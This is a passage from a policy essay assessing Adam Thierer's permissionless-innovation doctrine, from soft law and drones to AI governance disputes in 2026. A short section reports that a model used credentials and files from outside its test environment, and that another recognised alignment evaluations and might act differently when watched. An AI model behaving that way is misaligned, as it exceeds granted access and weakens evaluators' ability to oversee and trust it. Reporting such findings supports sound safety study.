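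The recommendations set no penalty for companies that ignored them. The document has no sign-up procedure or monitoring, and even a company that publicly endorsed it could hardly violate it, because it only suggests what companies should consider. An advertising association's representative said in Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices* that the 28 months of talks had left participants "better informed". Consumer advocates replied in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) that the document's one merit was that it helped make the case for legislation.

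Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of people's faces, and it lets people sue. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case under it.

Thierer acknowledges in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* that not all such talks have "borne fruit", and he mentions the walkout. He also cites a 2013 code on mobile apps and a 2016 agreement on drone privacy, on which participants did reach consensus. He thinks soft law works better for technical standards than for contested values like privacy. That is plausible, but people often want a new technology regulated because of contested values.

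### Is soft law permission without accountability?

Other soft law constrains companies even though it is officially nonbinding. The FDA prints "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" at the top of each page of its guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices. Thierer concedes that companies tend to follow such guidance anyway to avoid trouble with the agency. He leaves open the questions of where advice ends and threats begin, and whether it is fair to hold companies to standards that never went through formal rulemaking.

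The FDA can keep a medical device off the market, while NTIA had nothing to withhold from a company that refused to compromise. A "nonbinding" FDA recommendation can therefore become an informal condition of permission, which Thierer's doctrine opposes. Such a recommendation also has fewer safeguards than a formal rule, which normally requires public comment and can be challenged in court by companies.

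The 2018 slides list several of these problems, including weak congressional oversight and uncertainty about how to challenge an agency's informal actions. To prevent "soft despotism", they suggest White House review of guidance documents, budget cuts for agencies that abuse their power and less deference from judges. Dickinson is more critical, arguing that when guidance and informal enforcement replace rulemaking, the process becomes less transparent and regulators escape democratic accountability. Someone who shares Thierer's dislike of new technology laws could therefore still object to governing through guidance and informal enforcement instead.

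Researchers have less evidence on whether companies follow soft law than on how organizations design it. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) describes a review that tested soft-law programs from around the world against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds of the programs had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. The more effective ones had credible indirect enforcement and a reputation for legitimacy.

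This finding is a problem for Thierer, who himself says that soft law often develops "in the shadow of hard law". If companies cooperate partly because they fear something worse, then weakening agencies' formal powers would also weaken the voluntary codes. The European Union has taken the opposite course. Its Digital Services Act, a binding law on online services, provides for soft-law instruments and for their enforcement, as *Soft law, hardcore?* (Panahi and de Bittencourt Siqueira, 2024) explains.

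### Can responsible innovation stay voluntary?

Responsible innovation is a movement to build ethical and social aims into research and product design from the start. In a 2017 essay on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer argued that it is compatible with a permissionless default. A company can design for privacy and safety, consult the public and follow a code of conduct without a regulator's approval. He told his allies not to dismiss the movement as "repackaged Ludditism", and he thought soft-law processes were already putting its principles into practice. One of his examples was the process on facial recognition, which the advocates had walked out of two years earlier.

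Thierer's proviso is that these anticipatory efforts "don't become formal regulatory proposals". Supporters of responsible innovation would probably disagree among themselves about whether to accept this. Walter Valdivia and David Guston, whose 2015 Brookings Institution paper Thierer quotes, say that responsible innovation is not a doctrine of regulation and expands researchers' options, but they also want society to choose among technological paths more democratically. René von Schomberg, who wrote a leading definition of the idea, sees a place for the precautionary principle, including temporary licensing where necessary, so for him the proviso would rule out a possible remedy before anyone had looked for the problem.

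Supporters could also cite the four dimensions of responsible innovation that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed in 2013: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. The facial recognition talks included the advocates, but their objections changed very little. This resembles Dotson's complaint about "innovation without representation". Thierer could answer that a legislature may ignore objections too, although voters can at least replace legislators.

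The proviso is also hard to apply because Thierer classifies policies inconsistently. In the 2017 essay, he counts a government campaign to educate people about risks as a mild form of precaution, but in his 2020 article on soft law, he lists the same kind of campaign among "the very softest of soft law options".

### Evasive entrepreneurs

Some innovators don't wait for either kind of law. *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (Thierer, 2020), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, defines evasive entrepreneurs as innovators "who do not always conform to social or legal norms". Technological civil disobedience means using technology to disobey laws that people find offensive, confusing, expensive "or perhaps just annoying and irrelevant". Innovation arbitrage means moving an idea or business to the jurisdiction that treats it best. The 2018 slides give Uber and Airbnb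 as examples of evasion, and the genetic-testing company 23andMe's business in Britain as an example of arbitrage.

Thierer argues that evasion improves government as well as products. He draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who thought organizations perform better when people can leave them. In Cato Unbound's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* (2020), he describes innovative acts as "mini-rebellions". Once many people rely on an unauthorized service, officials have to change the rule or take the service away from voters. Cracking down may only increase evasion, which he calls the "compliance paradox".

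When the COVID-19 pandemic caused a shortage of hand sanitizer in early 2020, for example, distilleries started making it. According to the Mercatus Center, evasive entrepreneurs ignored rules that stood in the way of this and other urgent products, and governments then suspended the rules. The FDA allowed distillers to make sanitizer under a temporary policy, which it ended at the close of 2021. The emergency probably explains much of why the exemption came so quickly. The usual rules also had a purpose, since the FDA found poisonous methanol in a number of sanitizers in 2020.

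Evasion is hard to reconcile with the rule of law, under which the same rules apply to everyone, including people who dislike them. A taxi driver who pays for a license loses business to a rival who doesn't. Protesters who practice civil disobedience traditionally break the law openly and accept the punishment, but Thierer's definition requires neither, and a company may make money from its disobedience. The 2018 slides describe the result as "spontaneous private deregulation", in which the laws remain but lose their practical effect. Officials can then enforce them against some people but not others.

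Thierer asks for tolerance of only "a certain amount" of evasion, and he still wants people to pursue reform through courts and elections. The slides also propose a "Parity Provision", under which no company would face stricter rules than its least regulated competitor. This would be fairer to the taxi driver. But if the comparison included companies that ignore the law, the company that evaded the rules most successfully would set the standard for its competitors.

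Evasion of a law is most useful as a guide to reforming it when a service's customers understand the risks and bear them themselves. It is a poor guide when the harm falls on other people, because the service's popularity with its customers is then weak evidence of how much harm it does.

### Can law be both too slow and too strong?

Thierer holds that law cannot keep up with technology and that regulation will stifle innovation. These claims seem at first to conflict, since a government too slow to control an industry should also be too slow to stifle it.

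A distinction in the 2018 slides resolves part of the conflict. Some technologies, such as commercial drones and medical devices, are "born captive" because an agency already has authority over them. An old rule can block these products because nobody has updated it. Others, such as smartphone apps and social networks, are "born free" because no specific law or agency governs them. Slow lawmaking gives the companies that make them time to grow.

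The conflict is harder to remove for technologies that are born free, because new laws are not much of a threat if they almost never catch up with the technology. Some laws do catch up, such as a 2024 Mississippi law, cited by Dickinson, that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. Although the law came many years after social networks did, it had a large effect on small services.

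A law can also fail to stop the conduct it targets while burdening other people. Thierer says the federal anti-spam law of 2003 did little to stop spam, but legitimate businesses had to comply with it.

The two claims are therefore compatible if the first means only that law tends to arrive late and fit badly. That version of the pacing problem is a good reason to write general rules and revise them often, but it doesn't make hard law futile. Thierer accepts that governments will sometimes catch up. If he insisted that control had become impossible, he would have little reason to fear regulation, or to rely on courts and consumer protection agencies, which would have the same trouble keeping up.

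## How has the doctrine been applied, from drones to AI?

In the 2014 edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer named technologies he thought regulators might spoil, including commercial drones, smart cars, 3D printing, home genetic tests and Internet-connected everyday devices. Enough time has passed to compare his advice with what happened. But he and his colleagues picked these examples to make a case, so they illustrate the doctrine without testing it. A test would need a sample of technologies that were not chosen for their promise, including some that regulators were right to block.

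### Drones and driverless cars

In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to open the national airspace to commercial drones by 2015. Until it had general rules, the agency banned commercial flights except by operators with individual exemptions. In a 2013 filing, Thierer and two Mercatus colleagues urged the FAA to treat the airspace as a platform for innovation, like the Internet, and not to restrict drones over privacy harms that nobody had yet shown.

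The FAA's rules, which took effect in August 2016, let anyone who passed a written test fly a small drone for business, as long as it stayed in sight and generally below 400 feet. The agency had granted a little over 5,000 exemptions under the old system, and by 2025 it had registered more than 400,000 commercial drones. Drones also became cheaper and better, but growth on that scale would have been hard if every operator had needed an exemption. Operators must still pass the test before flying, so the 2016 rules resemble a driving license more than the open Internet. Flights beyond the operator's sight, which home delivery usually requires, still needed special approval when the FAA proposed general rules for them in August 2025.

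Thierer and Ryan Hagemann advised governments to let companies experiment with driverless cars and leave the courts to decide who pays for crashes. Federal regulators mostly did so, issuing voluntary guidance from 2016. Arizona imposed few conditions, while California required permits for testing and for carrying paying passengers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering the public rides without a human driver in Phoenix in October 2020. California did not let it charge for such rides in San Francisco until August 2023.

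Driverless cars are probably Thierer's best case. Waymo's researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025 and estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. If that estimate is roughly right, it supports Wildavsky's point that delay can itself be dangerous.

The permissive approach did harm too. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. California's permits also proved useful after a car belonging to Waymo's rival Cruise dragged an injured woman about 20 feet in October 2023. The state suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented safety information, and Waymo went on operating. A lawsuit would have taken much longer to get Cruise's cars off the road.

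### 23andMe's genetic test

23andMe sold a $99 kit that used a saliva sample to tell customers about their ancestry and health risks. In November 2013 the FDA ordered it to stop marketing the health service because the company had not shown that the results were accurate. The agency worried that false results for breast cancer risk could lead women to have unnecessary surgery or skip screening they needed. Thierer gave the order as an example of precaution. He cited a *Wired* essay whose title predicted that regulating 23andMe "to death" would not stop genetic testing.

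The essay was right about that. The FDA allowed reports on ten conditions in 2017 and on three variants of the breast cancer genes in 2018, after the company supplied evidence of accuracy. Customers went several years without health reports, but the later reports were more reliable.

The worst harm came from a data breach in 2023, when hackers obtained personal information about 6.9 million 23andMe customers. The company agreed the next year to pay $30 million, less than $5 for each person affected, and filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. A nonprofit led by its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business and its genetic database for $305 million. The FDA's order had concerned accuracy and would not have prevented the breach, which supports Thierer's view that rules written in advance can miss the harms that occur. But the remedy after the fact was also poor, because people cannot change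 their DNA as they would a stolen password.

### The case against him: insecure devices

In *The Connected World*, Thierer (2015) told a Senate committee that policy for the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections) should be "responsive, not anticipatory". He wanted officials to encourage, but not require, companies to design for privacy and security, with the Federal Trade Commission as a backstop.

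The testimony cited forecasts for the number of connected devices in 2020, ranging from 25 billion (Gartner) to 212 billion (IDC). The research firm IoT Analytics later counted about 12 billion for that year and 21 billion for 2025. The firms used different definitions, but the benefits Thierer warned against losing arrived more slowly than most of these forecasts suggested, even without strict American rules.

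His advice on security fared worse. In 2016 malware called Mirai took over as many as 600,000 cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying default passwords. That October attackers used such devices to overwhelm Dyn, a company that directed traffic to many websites, and cut off Twitter, Netflix and others for many Americans. Camera buyers hardly noticed, so they had little reason to pay for better security, and the victims could not easily sue a manufacturer in China.

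A modest, inexpensive rule made in advance would have helped. Since 2020, California has required devices to either have a unique password or make users set their own, and Britain banned universal default passwords in 2024. Thierer could rightly reply that later malware exploited other flaws, which a password rule would not have fixed, but that is only a reason not to rely on that rule alone.

He was more accurate about wearable cameras. In the 2014 book he suggested that social norms might decide the fate of Google Glass, glasses that could film people. Google stopped selling the consumer version in January 2015 after weak sales and widespread mockery. But the norm did not last, and by early 2025 Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica had sold two million pairs of camera glasses.

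### The default for AI

Thierer applied the same reasoning to AI in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He called his default the "proactionary principle", a term from the philosopher Max More. He treated it as another name for permissionless innovation, with the same burden of proof. He argued that most algorithmic failures would be "mundane and difficult to foresee in advance", so developers would find and fix them only through use.

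He made exceptions, writing that precaution is "the right default" for autonomous weapons and perhaps for some police uses of algorithmic profiling. He worded his test for such cases more loosely than before. In 2016 he had joined several conditions with "and", but his 2022 list ends with harms that are "catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". If meeting any one condition were enough, a driverless car might qualify. He evidently did not mean that, because he said the vast majority of AI technologies fall outside the test.

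Instead of licensing, he recommended his usual after-the-fact remedies, including agencies' powers to recall products, and soft law such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In an April 2023 report for R Street, he also endorsed "safety by design", provided that developers could pursue it flexibly.

### Existential risk and the 2023 call for a pause

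In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thierer and two co-authors replied on April 6 with "Stop the AI Pause", according to a list of his work on the Technology Liberation Front (2023). That June, Thierer (2023) gave a much longer answer in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*.

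The opponent he took most seriously was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that the approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and he listed measures such as restricting access to materials and setting up surveillance that could stop destructive acts.

Thierer again accepted some precaution for autonomous weapons. For more general AI, he argued mainly that a pause was not feasible. Many countries would refuse to join while their adversaries kept working, and a world regulator strong enough to force them would itself be dangerous. He wanted constant communication among governments and developers, along with informal international norms, while the United States kept up with its rivals' capabilities.

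These objections to a global ban are serious, but they don't rebut Bostrom's point about trial and error, because a danger can be real even if nobody has found a workable way to control it. They also don't rule out less ambitious measures, such as requiring American companies to test a model before releasing it.

Thierer doubted that governments could control "compute", the processing power behind advanced AI. He argued that uranium is scarce and hard to handle, while code is intangible and people can do AI research on ordinary computers. That describes running or adapting a small model well, but training the most advanced models takes enormous data centers, which regulators can find. *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which Thierer wrote with Nicholas Thielman and the R Street Institute published, itself cites a projection of $10.3 trillion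 in AI construction between 2025 and 2032.

His argument is stronger once a developer has published a trained model, because anyone can copy it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, from China, was about three months behind the best closed ones. A rule for American laboratories could therefore gain time, but perhaps not much.

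### Can developers still learn by trial and error?

AI has changed a great deal since Thierer called most of its failures mundane. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

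These abilities make some large harms, such as automated cyberattacks, easier to imagine, but they also increase the benefits people would lose from a delay. Thierer's 2022 conclusion depended on people being able to notice and correct AI's failures, not on AI staying weak. Recent evidence on whether people can do so is mixed.

Anthropic's tests of its Mythos models, which Help Net Security described in November 2026, give Thierer some support. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39 percent of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent. Anthropic found a fault and greatly reduced it in the next version, much as Wildavsky would have expected.

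The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model that can recognize a test may behave differently outside it, so developers can learn less from a good result. This weakens the case for waiting for visible failures, and also the case for licensing, because a regulator would depend on similar tests.

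### Thierer's positions in 2026

On March 26, 2026, Thierer (2026) testified to a House subcommittee about the Telecommunications Act of 1996. His testimony was about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rather than AI, but he repeated the history on which his AI argument relies. He said smartphones, online commerce and video streaming grew quickly because they escaped "Mother, May I" licensing. He asked Congress to phase out most of the older rules over two or three years and to keep the FCC from becoming a "Federal Computer Commission".

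In 2015 he told senators that Congress had "embraced permissionless innovation" by passing the 1996 law. In an essay attached to the 2026 testimony, he wrote instead that the best thing about the law was what it did not do. Congress had mostly looked backward, he argued, and regulators were busy with telephones, cable and broadcasting. He still favored light regulation, but gave less credit to deliberate policy and more to luck.

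A dispute over Anthropic then put more pressure on his doctrine. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the order's legal authority under export control law "plausible" but the facts "murky".

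Chilson and Thierer (2026) objected to the Commerce order two days later in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. They had opposed an earlier suggestion by Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, for an "FDA for AI" that would license advanced models. They thought the order was worse because a few officials had removed a product used by millions without explaining why. They warned that companies would hold back new models if the government could do this at any time.

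The order falls partly on each side of Thierer's distinction between rules before release and remedies afterwards. The government acted on models already available, and his 2022 essay had listed recall powers among his preferred tools. But the government then required a license for further distribution. His strongest objection was about the rule of law, because nobody outside the government knew what standard the models had failed.

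Chilson and Thierer concluded that Congress should pass "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards and civilian control. They did not say whether officials could block a release under it. Even so, they were asking for a law aimed at one class of technology before a catastrophe, a major departure from Thierer's 2014 demand for evidence of actual harm.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that went much further. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarize its main provisions:

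- Nobody could develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence".
- Other advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models.
- Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".
- The United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

Thierer and Thielman called this "AI authoritarianism" and warned of damage to growth, security and free speech. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation added that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026).

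The critics' best argument is that prosecutors might apply the bill's definition to products already on sale, because it covers systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". That is closer to the catastrophic, irreversible harm for which Thierer himself accepts precaution, so the disagreement there is mostly about how likely and how near the danger is.

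Thierer and Thielman are less convincing about Sanders's motives. They see a contradiction in his wanting to restrict AI after proposing that the public own half of the leading companies, and they suggest that his real aim may be control. But a government can forbid the most dangerous version of a product and still want a share of the profits from the rest.

### The case for approval before release

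Support for approval in advance extends beyond the left. Reason (2025) criticized a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. Sanders defends his own bill by saying that the companies' leaders admit they do not fully understand what they are building.

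The main argument for such bills is the familiar one that some harms can't be undone. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic engineered with its model, or recall a model that people had already downloaded.

Some developers now want limits too. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a June essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted the government to have power to "block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks. Outside assessors would examine the models, and the power would cover only four risks. Chilson and Thierer expected Anthropic to use the June order to promote "FDA-style" licensing. Amodei's proposal would amount to licensing if a company had to wait for a favorable assessment before releasing its model, but it could be narrower if the company were free to release the model unless the assessment found a serious danger.

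On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. An agreement among companies would not require a regulator's permission, so it is compatible with the letter of Thierer's doctrine, but it reverses his burden of proof by placing it on developers.

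Chilson and Thierer quote David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Large companies can benefit from rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow, which is a reason to examine the details of the large companies' proposals. But this does not show that the danger is imaginary, and these rules would bind the large companies first.

### How closely does US policy follow the doctrine?

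American policy in late 2026 follows Thierer's advice in some places and departs sharply from it in others. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This arrangement looks much like the soft law Thierer recommends. The June order makes the accord less voluntary, because the companies know what the government can do to a model it distrusts.

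Hardware policy has moved toward requiring permission. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thielman describes broad bans on foreign-made drones and communications equipment. The FCC has blocked sales of new foreign-made home routers unless the maker gets a "conditional approval". Thielman thinks the bans are disruptive and poorly matched to their national security purpose.

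The strongest case for Thierer's influence on policy is from 2025. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), presented to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on April 3, proposed a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation. The House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation in May, and *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained it to the public while Congress was still considering it. The sequence is suggestive, but it does not establish that lawmakers got the idea from Thierer. His invitations to testify show that he had access to Congress, but not that he changed its decisions.

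The moratorium was stricter than his doctrine. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, the House version would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any rule on AI, which it defined broadly. That would apparently have included rules responding to proven harms, which his doctrine allows. Negotiators later added an exception for generally applicable laws, but Congress removed the moratorium before passing the bill.

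After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, Thierer predicted more investigations than legislation, and expected states to add more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and robots. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, was more hopeful. He thought the two sides might settle on a modest federal law, because any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.
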